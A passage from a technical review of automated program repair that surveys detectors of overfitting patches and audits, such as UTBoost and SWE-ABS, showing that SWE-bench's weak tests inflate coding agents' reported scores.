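The method applies to two systems, or two ways of choosing among the same candidates, that each submit one patch per fault. Nafis illustrates it with four faults. On the first, A submits a correct patch and B a wrong one. On the second, both submit the same patch, so it can't separate them. On the third, A submits an unlabelled patch and B a wrong one. On the fourth, A submits a wrong patch and B an unlabelled one. Let a and b be 1 if the unlabelled patch from A or B is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The difference between their success rates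 is

(1 + a − b) / 4.

A's lead over B ranges from 0 percentage points, if only B's patch is correct, to 50, if only A's is. The range includes a tie, so the comparison is open. If a new test shows that B's patch is wrong, the range becomes 25 to 50 points, and A wins whether or not its own patch is correct. If the test instead shows that A's patch is wrong, the range becomes 0 to 25 points and the comparison stays open.

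A failing test can prove a patch wrong if the expected output is right, but a patch that passes may still fail on an untested input. Tests can therefore only change an unknown label to "wrong", and more testing can only move the range towards the value it would have if every unlabelled patch were wrong. Without the first fault, the difference would be (a − b)/3, which would be zero if every unlabelled patch were wrong. Further tests could then never show that either system is better. Only evidence that a patch is correct could show that, such as a review or a proof that it behaves like the developers' fix.

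Nafis applied the method to 55,466 patches that 14 language-model configurations had generated for 488 Defects4J faults. Only 3.9% of the patches lacked a label. The existing labels were enough to decide 12 of 16 comparisons between a learned patch-selection method and its rivals, but not the four against its closest competitors. Counting every unlabelled patch as incorrect would have given the learned method three additional wins that the labels did not support.

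### Correct patches recorded as failures

The same archive contained wrong test results. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and such a copy should pass the tests. Nafis found 1,871 copies by comparing the code without its comments and spacing. The archive listed 201 of them (10.7%) as failures.

The errors did not affect all models equally. On the 51 faults for which both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had reproduced the developers' fix, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failing but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Most of GPT-4's recorded failures were compilation errors. Nafis reran 80 of the failed copies from across the archive, and 68 of the 71 runs that reached a verdict passed. Other recorded failures from the most affected models were mostly real, since 147 of 152 failed again.

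These false rejections distort both the repair rate and the overfitting share. Suppose a model produces 60 correct patches and 20 overfitting ones, and the test system wrongly fails a third of the correct patches. That leaves 60 plausible patches, 40 of them correct, so the measured overfitting share is 33% instead of 25%. If GPT-4's other correct patches were wrongly rejected as often as its copies of the developers' fix, the archive would make GPT-4 look less capable and more prone to overfitting than it was.

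## Methods for filtering out overfitting patches

After a patch passes the tests, a repair tool can run it through a filter that estimates whether it is correct and discards it if it seems incorrect, before a developer sees it. Prophet makes a similar estimate earlier, when it ranks candidate patches to decide which to test first. The share of overfitting patches that developers see therefore depends on how a tool selects patches as well as how it generates them.

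A filter can err by accepting an overfitting patch or by rejecting a correct one. Suppose a tool produces C correct and W overfitting patches, and the filter catches a fraction d of the overfitting patches and loses a fraction l of the correct ones. The overfitting share among the remaining patches is

(1 − d)W / [(1 − d)W + (1 − l)C].

If 20 patches are correct and 80 are overfitting, a filter that removes 75% of the overfitting patches and 10% of the correct ones leaves 20 overfitting and 18 correct. The share of overfitting patches falls from 80% to 53%. A filter that rejects patches at random removes the same fraction of both kinds on average, so the share stays at about 80%.

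### Searching for inputs that expose the patch

*Identifying Test-Suite-Overfitted Patches through Test Case Generation* (Xin and Reiss, 2017) presents DiffTGen, a tool that looks for inputs on which a patch changes the program's output.

1. DiffTGen adds a marker statement to the patched program, placed so that it runs only when the old and patched programs would take different paths.
2. The test generator EvoSuite searches for inputs that reach the marker.
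3. DiffTGen runs both programs on those inputs and compares their outputs.
4. If the outputs differ, an oracle decides which is right. If the patched program is wrong, the patch is overfitting and the input becomes a new test.

A Java function that converts words such as "yes" and "true" to a Boolean crashed on the input "tru". Nopol's patch prevented the crash but removed a check on the first letter of three-letter words. DiffTGen found the input "@es", for which the patched function returns true instead of false.

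Xin and Reiss tested DiffTGen on 89 patches from four Java tools. They judged 10 correct because they matched the developers' fixes, and treated the other 79 as probably overfitting. DiffTGen identified 39 of the 79 (49%) as overfitting and rejected none of the 10. For 17 of the 89 patches, no generated input reached the changed code, and for 11 more the inputs produced no difference in output.

The oracle in this experiment was the developers' fixed program, which nobody has when a bug is new. The main obstacle to filtering by tests is that a computer can generate thousands of inputs but generally can't work out the right output for each. Xin and Reiss acknowledge that a person would usually have to answer the question in step 4.

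Even with a reliable oracle, the new tests seldom led to a correct repair. When Xin and Reiss added them to the test suites and reran the tools on the 39 cases, only one case gained correct patches, and 36 ended with no patch. In 33 of those 36, the tool's search space contained no correct patch.

*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* had similarly found that generated tests changed which patch Nopol produced but seldom made the patch correct. In a later version of that experiment by Yu and colleagues, as summarised by Wu and colleagues, the extra tests reduced regressions in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but they improved incomplete fixes in two cases and made them worse in two. Expected outputs copied from the faulty program can preserve the fault, as in the absolute-value example.

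### Looking only for crashes and memory errors

Crashes, memory errors and memory leaks are wrong in any program, so a filter can detect them without knowing the expected output. *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues, 2017) presents Opad, a filter based on this idea. A fuzzer randomly alters the developers' test inputs and keeps the variants that reach new code. Opad runs the old and patched programs on these inputs, checks both for these failures, and rejects the patch if the patched program does worse than the old one on any input.

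Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitting patches (75%) that GenProg, AE, Kali and SPR had produced for C programs. However, 238 of the 321 were SPR patches for a single libtiff defect. Without those, Opad rejected 83 of 189 (44%).

Yang and colleagues' check kept the correct patches for 10 defects and rejected those for 3. A correct patch can fail the check because the repaired program runs further than the old one and meets another bug. In one libtiff case, the faulty program exited before it reached an outdated assertion (a check that stops the program if a condition is false). The correctly patched program reached the assertion and crashed. Yang and colleagues reported the outdated assertion to libtiff's developers, who fixed it.

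Yang and colleagues also say that Opad helped SPR repair 12 defects correctly instead of 11. Their detailed results show that gain only when Opad checks just for crashes. With all of Opad's checks on, SPR gained the same defect but lost two others, for a total of 10.

### Comparing what the program executes

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, replaced the oracle with an assumption about correct patches: they should change how the program runs on failing tests and leave passing tests almost alone. Their method, PATCH-SIM, records the sequence of statements that each test executes before and after the patch. It measures the distance between the two sequences as

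1 − (length of the longest common subsequence) / (length of the longer sequence),

where the longest common subsequence is the longest series of statements that appears in both in the same order. Identical runs have a distance of 0. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the distance on any passing test is at least 0.25, or at least as large as the average distance on the failing tests. It can use generated inputs too, because it treats each one as passing or failing according to which existing test it most resembles when run on the faulty program.

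For example, one patch prevented a crash in a charting library by making the `draw` method return immediately. The tests all passed because they checked only that no exception occurred. But a test that used to execute the drawing code now skipped it, and this large change in execution reveals that the patch is overfitting.

PATCH-SIM caught 62 of 110 overfitting patches (56%) from earlier Java tools and rejected none of the 29 correct ones. Xiong and colleagues also ran it on 194 fixes by human developers, and it rejected 16 (8%). In 10 of those 16, the program behaved almost as before but executed different statements, for instance because the fix called another method that does the same job. On the same 110 overfitting patches, Opad caught none with up to 20 generated inputs per patch and 3 with up to 50. Java prevents most of the memory errors that Opad checks for.

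PATCH-SIM did worse on patches from a wider range of tools. *Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2019) reports that, on patches from 19 Java tools, PATCH-SIM caught 249 of 641 overfitting patches (39%) and wrongly rejected 51 of 237 correct ones (22%).

### Classifiers that learn from labelled patches

PATCH-SIM took about half an hour per patch in tests by Ye and colleagues. Their detector, ODS, took 13 seconds because it never runs the program. It describes each patch with 202 features of the code, such as whether the patch uses a global variable or moves existing code. A set of decision trees, trained on labeled patches, then estimates the probability that the patch is overfitting.

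On the patches from 19 tools, ODS caught 620 of 654 overfitting ones (95%) but wrongly rejected 66 of 248 correct ones (27%). That test split the patches at random, and Wu and colleagues warn that such splits can put closely related edits in both the training and test data. When Ye and colleagues tested ODS on projects absent from its training data, it caught 5,808 of 8,299 overfitting patches (70%) and wrongly rejected 327 of 1,725 correct ones (19%). In this second test, all the correct patches were human fixes and all the overfitting ones came from tools, so ODS may partly have learned to distinguish human-written code from tool-generated code.

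ODS can also reject a correct patch if its features don't capture the change. It rejected three patches identical to the developers' fixes. Each replaced a method call with a call to another version of the same method, which none of the 202 features describes.

*ComPass* trains a language model, BERT, to represent code as embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Its developers rewrote 485,106 code fragments with 18 rules that leave behaviour unchanged, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and trained BERT to give fragments with the same behaviour similar embeddings. They then trained BERT further, together with a classifier, on labelled patches.

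On 2,274 patches from more than 30 tools, ComPass had an accuracy of 88.4%, a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 88.7%. These figures imply that it identified about 88% of the overfitting patches and wrongly rejected about 12% of the correct ones. They also imply that about half of the test patches were correct, a far higher proportion than many repair tools achieve.

### Detectors against random selection

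In March 2026, Williams and colleagues tested whether detectors save developers any work. To get correct and overfitting patches in the proportions a developer would see, they used only collections in which every tool had the same time limit and computing environment. The two that qualified were the 819 patches from ten older Java tools and the 170 from RepairLLaMA.

The study selected six detectors, two of each main kind. Static detectors inspect the code, dynamic ones run it, and learned ones use a trained model. The selection excluded DiffTGen, which needs the developers' fix, and ODS, because the learned detector LLM4PatchCorrect had already outperformed earlier methods of its kind. One static detector crashed on more than half of the older tools' patches, so the study dropped it from the comparison.

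The baseline is a developer who reads a bug's patches in random order. If K of N patches are correct, the chance of finding at least one after reading n is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One bug in a charting library had 8 correct patches and 21 overfitting ones. A developer who reads 8 at random has a 95% chance of finding a correct one. With the detectors, the developer would have to read 2, 8 or 22 patches, and two detectors had thrown away all 8 correct ones.

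The older tools produced a correct patch for 45 bugs. The table counts the bugs for which reading patches in random order needed, with 95% confidence, no more patches than the detector. The third column is recalculated from the published results and leaves out 16 bugs that had only correct patches, because no detector could do better than random order on them.

| Detector | Random as good or better, of 45 bugs | Of the 29 bugs with both kinds of patch | Mean patches to read |
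|---|---|---|---|
| Static tool that scores how natural code looks | 32 (71%) | 16 (55%) | 8.5 |
| LLM4PatchCorrect (learned) | 34 (76%) | 18 (62%) | 10.4 |
| Invalidator (dynamic) | 37 (82%) | 21 (72%) | 8.6 |
| Tian and colleagues' classifier (learned) | 38 (84%) | 22 (76%) | 11.3 |
| FIXCHECK (dynamic) | 43 (96%) | 27 (93%) | 11.3 |
| Random reading, to 95% confidence | | | 9.0 |

LLM4PatchCorrect caught the most overfitting patches from the older tools. It rejected 87% of them, which lowered the overfitting share from 84% to 60%, but it also rejected 55% of the correct patches. Invalidator rejected only 8% of the correct patches but caught just 35% of the overfitting ones. Tian and colleagues' classifier rejected 71% of the overfitting patches and 73% of the correct ones, about what random rejection would achieve.

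On RepairLLaMA's patches, no detector did significantly better than chance by a measure that accounts for both accepting overfitting patches and rejecting correct ones. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected 77% of the overfitting patches but also 63% of the correct ones, while Invalidator rejected 12% of the overfitting patches and 11% of the correct ones.

The comparison with random reading is somewhat unfair to the detectors. Williams and colleagues assume that a developer using a detector reads every overfitting patch it accepts before reaching a correct one, whereas a developer reading at random can stop once there is a 95% chance of having read a correct patch. For one bug with 3 correct patches and 97 overfitting ones, a detector that accepted all 100 would score 98 patches to read, while random reading scores 63, although the developer would face the same 100 patches either way. The comparison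 also omits the 47 bugs for which every patch was wrong, where a strict filter would save the most work. The detectors also reject many correct patches, which doesn't depend on these choices and is the stronger reason to doubt that they are ready for use.

### How the mix of patches affects a detector's score

Researchers often tested earlier detectors on patch sets that may not reflect what repair tools produce in practice, according to Williams and colleagues. Many sets combined patches from tools run under different conditions. Some included human fixes or artificially increased the number of correct patches to balance the correct and overfitting classes. Williams and colleagues accept using such sets to measure how well a detector classifies patches, but not to judge whether it would help developers.

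When correct patches are scarce, overfitting patches make up a larger share of those a filter accepts, even if its error rates stay the same. If ComPass had the same error rates on the older tools' 129 correct and 690 overfitting patches as on its own test set, about 42% of the patches it accepted would be overfitting, compared with about 12% on a set that is half correct.

Detectors can also make more errors when tested on a different set of patches. Wu and colleagues describe a 2023 reassessment of nine detectors on 1,988 patches from the repair tool PraPR, of which only 83 were correct. The learned and similarity-based detectors performed worse than in earlier evaluations. Among the patches PATCH-SIM could handle, it flagged 210 of 493 overfitting patches and wrongly rejected 3 of 10 correct ones.

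The best evidence for detectors comes from PRISM, a 2025 detector that Williams and colleagues did not test. Its developers counted how often the top-ranked patch for a bug was correct across ten repair tools. Wu and colleagues report that this count rose from 176 to 185 with PRISM and fell to 127 with PATCH-SIM. PRISM also reduced the number of patches to read before the first correct one by 12%, from 609 to 537. A filter can therefore help without losing correct repairs overall, though the gain in this experiment was modest.

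### Tests that coding agents write for themselves

Coding agents often filter their own patches by writing a test that reproduces the reported problem, then revising or discarding patches that fail it. Projects such as UTBoost and SWE-ABS strengthen SWE-bench's tests for bugs that developers have already fixed. But an agent facing a new bug has only its own reading of the report, so its test and its patch can contain the same mistake. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites an experiment in which tests written after seeing an incorrect program detected fewer faults than tests written independently.

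These tests can also reject good patches. Wu and colleagues report results from SWT-Bench, a benchmark for tests written from problem reports. When its developers filtered generated patches with such tests, 47.8% of the accepted patches passed the benchmark's own tests, but the filter discarded four-fifths of the patches that would have passed.

A test can reproduce a bug and still fail to separate correct patches from incorrect ones. SWEPatchTest, a 2026 benchmark with 619 tasks, checks generated tests against many patches for each bug. In the best configuration, the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' fix for 59% of tasks. Only 9% of tasks had tests that also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled incorrect. Some labels may be wrong because they come from the original benchmarks' tests, and the stricter requirement gets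 harder to meet as more patches are sampled.

Many of an agent's checks don't test the bug. Xu and Wu give the example of a date-formatting function that handles regional formats wrongly. An agent edits it and then checks that the output is a string, but that check would have passed before the edit too.

To measure how often an agent's passing checks provide no evidence that its patch fixed the bug, researchers recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran after its first edit to the program on 110 SWE-bench Verified and SWE-rebench tasks. They replayed each check on the faulty program, the agent's version and the developers' fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46% provided no such evidence. In 24% of the runs without added feedback, the agent submitted a patch with only these uninformative checks in its favour. Those patches weren't necessarily wrong, and some of the checks could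 still catch regressions.

An agent can replay a check on the faulty program during a repair, because this doesn't require the developers' fix. Xu and Wu told some agents whenever a passing check also passed on the faulty program, and gave others only a general reminder to consider their evidence. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the specific feedback lowered the share of runs that ended without relevant evidence by 7.8 percentage points more than the reminder did. This was less than the 10 points Xu and Wu had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The better evidence brought no detectable change in how many bugs Sol repaired. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder helped, but the specific feedback had no detectable additional effect.

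## Stronger tests applied to SWE-bench results

SWE-bench counts a coding agent's patch as a success if it passes the benchmark's tests, regardless of how the agent checked it. Developers of many leading agents publish the patches behind their scores, so researchers can run the same patches against additional tests. Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests can lower the score of a fixed set of patches but not raise it, because every patch still has to pass the original tests. A lower score is therefore evidence that the original was inflated only if the patches that fail the new tests are incorrect.

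### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each SWE-bench task comes from a pull request, a set of changes that a developer submitted to a project to resolve a reported problem. The benchmark separates the changes to the program, which become the reference patch, from the changes to the tests. The agent receives the problem report and the old version of the project. To grade its patch, SWE-bench adds the developer's test changes and runs the test files that the pull request modified. Two groups of tests must pass:

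- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old program and pass once the reference patch is in place. Every task has at least one.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the reference patch. They check that the agent's patch hasn't broken existing behaviour.

The developer wrote the new tests to confirm one fix and had no reason to anticipate mistakes in other people's attempts. SWE-bench also does not run test files that the pull request did not change, so a patch can pass even if it breaks a feature covered by the project's other tests.

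Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, give an example from Django. The function `escape` makes text safe to display on a web page, and `urlize` reverses this before it processes web addresses. The developers changed `escape`'s output format and updated `urlize` to match, but their test checks only `escape`. The agent TRAE changed only `escape`, and its patch passed even though `urlize` still expected the old format.

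To see how common such gaps are, Li and colleagues made small, behaviour-changing edits to the reference patches of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In 385 tasks (77%), at least one altered patch passed SWE-bench's tests. Most of these came from a language model that could see the tests and had instructions to get past them, so 77% is the share of tasks with a gap, not the share of agents' patches that are wrong. The researchers then examined 77 of these tasks:

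- in 43, the tests tried too few inputs;
- in 15, they skipped a path through the code that the fix also changed;
- in 13, they checked the result too loosely;
- in 6, they ran in an unrealistically clean environment.

### A first audit by hand

*SWE-Bench+* (2024) is an early audit of patches by SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4. The agent was listed as resolving 286 of the full benchmark's 2,294 tasks, but only 251 of its patches passed every test according to the test logs. The researchers compared these 251 patches with the developers' fixes and judged 78 (31%) wrong or incomplete and 91 correct. They set aside the other 82 because the solution had leaked into the task's own text, where the agent could have copied it.

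The resolve rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97%, a figure that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats. Weak tests account for less than half of the fall. The lower rate counts only the 91 correct patches, so it excludes 78 wrong patches (3.4 percentage points), 82 with leaked solutions (3.6 points) and 35 without a confirmed pass (1.5 points). A leaked solution makes a task too easy, but the patch may still be correct.

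This audit is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only one agent, with an old model, and uses the full benchmark rather than the subset that human reviewers later screened.

### Running the rest of the developers' tests

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 plausible patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. They first ran all of each project's test files, not only those the pull request had modified. They ignored tests of coding style and ran the tests 20 times on the reference version to filter out unreliable ones.

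Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed. The agents' resolve rates fell by 4.5 points on average. CodeStory, the best of the three, lost 8.4% of its passing patches, and OpenHands, the weakest, lost 7.2%, a difference of only a few patches.

These failures are strong evidence of regressions because the project's developers wrote the tests. For example, one CodeStory patch changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and the existing decoder for that format could no longer read the result.

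Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find errors that no developer had tested for. It traces which functions lead to the changed code, then gives a small language model the agent's patch and the reference patch and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff produced such a test for 260 patches (29.6%), including 215 that had passed all the developers' tests.

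A patch that behaves differently may still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 (28.6%) certainly wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, which rejected valid points because it misclassified their coordinates as imaginary. The patch switched off the check in the mode where this happened, so SymPy also accepted points with coordinates that were actually imaginary.

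In most uncertain cases, the problem report didn't make clear whether the patch was correct. In one case, a plotting library crashed when users saved a figure attached to a window, and the person who filed the report asked only for the crash to stop. The agent's patch dropped the link to the window when saving and left it empty on loading. The developers' fix kept the link available.

Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the sample to estimate the total number of wrong patches. They also added 23 that had failed a developer test but that PatchDiff had not flagged:

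260 × 22/77 + 23 ≈ 97 wrong patches, or 11% of 877.

The three agents' average resolve rate was 58.5%, so the inflation is about 6.4 points (the paper's abstract says 6.2). This estimate treats every uncertain patch as correct. If all 51 uncertain patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 270 wrong patches and an inflation of 18 points. Most of this range comes from unclear requirements, which more testing can't resolve.

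### UTBoost and the errors in reading test results

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests for SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. When an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers reviewed the test and both patches to decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

Researchers found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents had produced 584 patches that passed the original tests for the 26 tasks, and new tests rejected 92 of those patches (15.7%). This percentage covers only tasks known to have weak tests, so it does not measure overfitting across the whole benchmark.

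In one task, a function in the charting library seaborn had to handle missing data when fitting a curve. The original test used missing values in both inputs. A patch from an IBM agent passed this test but raised an error when only one input had missing values.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found errors in how SWE-bench parses test results. Its parser extracts test names and results from the test log to produce the lists of tests that a patch must pass. When a log entry ran over two lines, the parser could record the wrong text as the test's name. In one Django task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. The lists contained errors in 271 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (54.2%). With a corrected parser, 79 patches that had counted as passes became failures.

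These 79 patches resemble the GenProg patches that passed because the test scripts ignored their output, which is a different problem from weak tests. Together, the new tests and the corrected parser rejected 169 patches from the 45 agents on the December 2024 Verified leaderboard. Based on the published scores, the agents fell by about 0.7 points on average, but 11 changed rank, and the top two, which had scored 55.0% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

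UTBoost can find a weak test only if an agent has already submitted a patch that exposes it. The next projects avoided this limit by creating their own wrong patches.

### How SWE-ABS builds harder tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these audits. The system first produces tests that reach more of the code, then looks for wrong patches that still pass them. It uses GPT-5 for most of the writing.

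1. **Write broader tests.** The model reads the problem report, the reference patch and the original tests, then writes tests for more unusual cases.
2. **Loosen them.** It looks for checks that depend on how the reference patch happens to work, such as the exact wording of an error message, and makes them more general.
3. **Cover the affected code.** SWE-ABS traces which lines in the same function or class supply data to the changed lines or use data from them. The model writes tests for any of these lines that no test has executed.
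4. **Create wrong patches.** The model alters the reference patch so that it is subtly wrong but still passes the original tests. It makes at most two such patches per task.
5. **Sort them.** Three language-model judgements, decided by majority vote, determine whether each altered patch is relevant and whether it really behaves differently from the reference.
6. **Adjust the tests.** If a wrong patch passes the tests from the first stage, the model writes a test to reject it. If an altered patch behaves like the reference but fails, the model relaxes the test responsible.

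In one task, the astronomy library Astropy had to accept "NO", which marks missing data in one file format, in any mixture of upper and lower case. The model's patch accepted only "NO" and "no". It passed the original tests, so the task needed a test with "No". People checked 100 of the judgements about whether an altered patch behaved like the reference patch, and agreed with 98 of them.

Yu, Cao and colleagues collected the patches of the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified as of 31 December 2025. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.78%) failed the new tests. The failed patches came from 251 of the 500 tasks, and the average resolve rate fell by 14.56 percentage points. The leader, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and another agent had the highest score on the new tests, 65.40%. On 150 tasks from the harder SWE-Bench Pro,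 the average fall was similar, at 16.46 points.

Asking a capable model for a broader set of tests exposed most of the inflation that SWE-ABS measured. These initial tests, before either stage of strengthening, lowered scores by 10.34 points. Improving their coverage increased the drop to 11.30 points, and strengthening them with deliberately wrong patches increased it to 14.56.

### A missing string conversion

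In one Django task, the developers changed how Django passes a database password to the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database system. The new code puts the password in an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program can hand to another. Python accepts only text there, so the developers' fix converts the password first:

```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)
```

Many agents wrote the same line without the conversion:

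```
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The two lines do the same thing when the password is text, such as `'secret'`. The original tests used only text passwords, so both lines passed. If the password is the number 123456, the first line converts it to the text `'123456'`, but the second leaves it as a number, which causes an error. SWE-ABS added a test with a numeric password, and it rejected 25 patches that had passed before.

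The difference in behaviour is real, but it doesn't clearly make all 25 patches wrong, and a lenient reviewer could accept them. In Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary, the problem report is a request for the new way of passing the password, with no mention of numeric passwords. Each agent submits one patch per task, so most of the 30 leading agents seem to have left out the conversion. The agents may tend to overlook the same things, or the requirement may be hard to infer without seeing the developers' code.

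Other rejections are harder to dispute. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button, which creates a copy of a record. The developers' fix made the button depend on permission to add records instead of permission to change them. One agent's patch required both, so the button stayed hidden from users who could add records but not change them. In another task, a patch for the documentation tool Sphinx printed the Python expression `A[()]` as `A[]`, which is not valid Python.

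Yu, Cao and colleagues sorted 100 rejected patches by kind of error and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Their conference slides give 46% and 29%, with more type and boundary errors. In both versions, at least three-quarters of the sampled rejections were due to faulty logic or incomplete fixes rather than small slips such as a missing conversion.

### Do higher-scoring agents lose a smaller share?

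SWE-ABS applied the same tests to every agent, so its results allow a fairer comparison between strong and weak systems than studies with different benchmarks and graders do. The relevant figure for each agent is the share of its passing patches that the new tests reject:

share lost = fall in resolve rate / original resolve rate.

For TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, the resolve rate falls by 16.6 percentage points from 78.8%, so the stronger tests reject 21.1% of the patches that passed the original tests (16.6/78.8). If every rejected patch is wrong and every remaining patch is correct, then 21.1% of the patches that originally passed were overfitting, and the original resolve rate was inflated by 16.6 points.

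The leading 30 agents had original scores between 70.4% and 78.8%, too close together to show much on their own. Yu, Cao and colleagues also published results for 29 language models with original scores from 8.0% to 74.4%, all running in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent that uses only shell commands. The table pools the published results within each group.

| Group | Mean original score | Mean score on the new tests | Fall, in points | Share lost |
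|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading agents, ranks 1–10 | 76.2% | 62.1% | 14.1 | 18.5% |
| Leading agents, ranks 11–20 | 73.7% | 59.1% | 14.6 | 19.8% |
| Leading agents, ranks 21–30 | 71.0% | 56.0% | 15.0 | 21.2% |
| Minimal agent, 4 models above 70% | 72.8% | 56.5% | 16.3 | 22.3% |
| Minimal agent, 9 models at 60–69% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 17.4 | 26.9% |
| Minimal agent, 7 models at 53–60% | 55.9% | 41.3% | 14.7 | 26.2% |
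| Minimal agent, 9 models at 8–35% | 18.9% | 13.7% | 5.2 | 27.5% |

In both lists, the highest-scoring group lost the smallest share, but the differences are modest. Among the 30 leading agents, the correlation between original score and share lost is −0.29, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few agents. With the minimal agent, the best four models scored almost four times as high as the weakest nine, but the share they lost was only about a fifth lower.

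The stronger tests lowered scores by 5.2 points for the nine weakest models and by 16.3 points for the four best. The original scores were therefore more inflated for the better models, as with the two invented systems discussed earlier.

One row in the published results looks wrong because it lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original score as 10.2%, although the same model solved about 40% of 449 Verified tasks in the experiment with generated tests. Without that row, the share lost in the last group is 27.4%.

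The rest of the agent matters at least as much as the model. Several models appear both in the minimal agent and in more elaborate ones:

| Model | Share lost in the minimal agent | Share lost in other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 22.9% | 14.4% (Sonar) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.5% | 15.5% (live-SWE-agent) |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 14.8% to 21.5% (three agents) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 29.3% | 16.9% to 22.1% (four agents) |

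Each model scored higher and lost a smaller share in the other, more elaborate agents than in the minimal agent. GPT-5 lost 14.8% in OpenHands, less than any model lost in the minimal agent. The elaborate agents may test their patches more thoroughly or choose among several attempts, but the published scores don't show which feature helps.

PROBE, a system by Li and colleagues, provides a partly independent check. It also writes tests to reject altered versions of the reference patch, but it uses a smaller model and different safeguards. It rejected 329 of about 3,850 passing patches (8.5%) from ten leading agents. The four highest-scoring agents lost 6.6% of their passing patches and the other six lost 9.9%, a difference in the same direction as in the earlier result.

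Neither study compares agents on the same set of solved tasks. A stronger agent passes more tasks, and the additional ones may have better or worse tests than the tasks that every agent passes. The table understates how much more reliable the stronger agents are on those shared tasks if the additional tasks have worse tests, and overstates it if they have better tests. The agents also date from 2025 or earlier, so the trend may not extend to current systems.

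### What happened to the ranking

All 30 leading agents changed rank under SWE-ABS. The former leader dropped to fifth, and live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro moved from second to first. Sonar rose from eighth to second, Bloop rose from 25th to 14th, and an earlier version of TRAE fell from seventh to 18th. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82, where 1 would mean no change.

Many of these agents were nearly tied initially, so a few rejected patches were enough to reverse their order. The first and fifth differed by 2.4 points, or 12 tasks, while the share of solved tasks that each agent lost ranged from 14% to 26%.

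The scores of the 29 models run in the minimal agent were much more spread out, and their ranking was far more stable. Twelve of them changed rank, none by more than three places. Weak tests therefore distort comparisons between agents with similar scores, but they don't make a weak model look better than a much stronger one.

### Do the new tests reject correct patches?

All of these projects use the reference patch to decide what the program should do, so a new test can enforce an arbitrary choice by the developers as if it were a requirement. SWE-ABS generated such a test for pytest, a testing tool that crashed when it displayed certain binary values. The developers' fix also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, which the problem report did not require. The test allowed at most 42 characters and would have rejected a sound fix with a different limit.

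The automatic safeguards in SWE-ABS did not catch this. Yu, Cao and colleagues then inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand, found such checks in 53 tasks, and revised or removed them before calculating the main results. They call the resulting 10.6% a false-negative rate, but Wu and colleagues point out that it counts tasks with a faulty test, not correct patches that a test rejected.

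Recalculating the published results with the original tests for the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total, and the average fall in the resolve rate from 14.56 points to 11.22. The corrected tests in these tasks therefore account for almost a quarter of all rejections, but the inflation is still considerable without them.

Nobody has established how many of the remaining rejections are mistaken. Yu, Cao and colleagues sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, with no category for patches that were correct. Wang and colleagues could not decide whether two-thirds of the patches that behaved differently from the reference were correct. Some of the 2,184 rejections probably involve the same kind of unstated requirement. If the tests wrongly rejected the same fraction of every agent's correct patches, all the shares in the first table would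 be too high, but their order would stay the same.

Wrong patches can also pass the new tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes the corrected resolve rate as an upper bound, because weak tests may remain in the half of the tasks where SWE-ABS rejected nothing. The rate is an upper bound only if the rejected patches are wrong. If the new tests also reject some correct patches, the true rate could be above or below the corrected one.

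Li and colleagues instead rewrote each reference patch in ways that keep its behaviour, such as renaming variables, and discarded any new test that failed on a rewritten version. A language model then screened out tests tied to the details of the reference patch. Together these checks removed 23% of the candidate tests. Two of the researchers reviewed 66 of the 329 rejected patches and found the rejections justified, apart from one ambiguous case. However, rewriting the code can't expose every arbitrary requirement. A rewritten pytest fix would still shorten the text to 42 characters, so only the language model's screening could remove a test that required that length.

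Eight agents appear in both the SWE-ABS and PROBE studies. SWE-ABS lowered their scores by 14.6 points on average, and PROBE lowered them by 7.2. The June 2025 version of TRAE lost the most in both studies, and live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro lost the least. The results agree more closely on which agents submit more faulty patches than on how many patches are faulty. SWE-ABS may have found twice as many errors, or it may have rejected more correct patches. Only a review of the patches on which the two sets of tests disagree could distinguish these explanations.

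## Benchmark tests that reject correct patches

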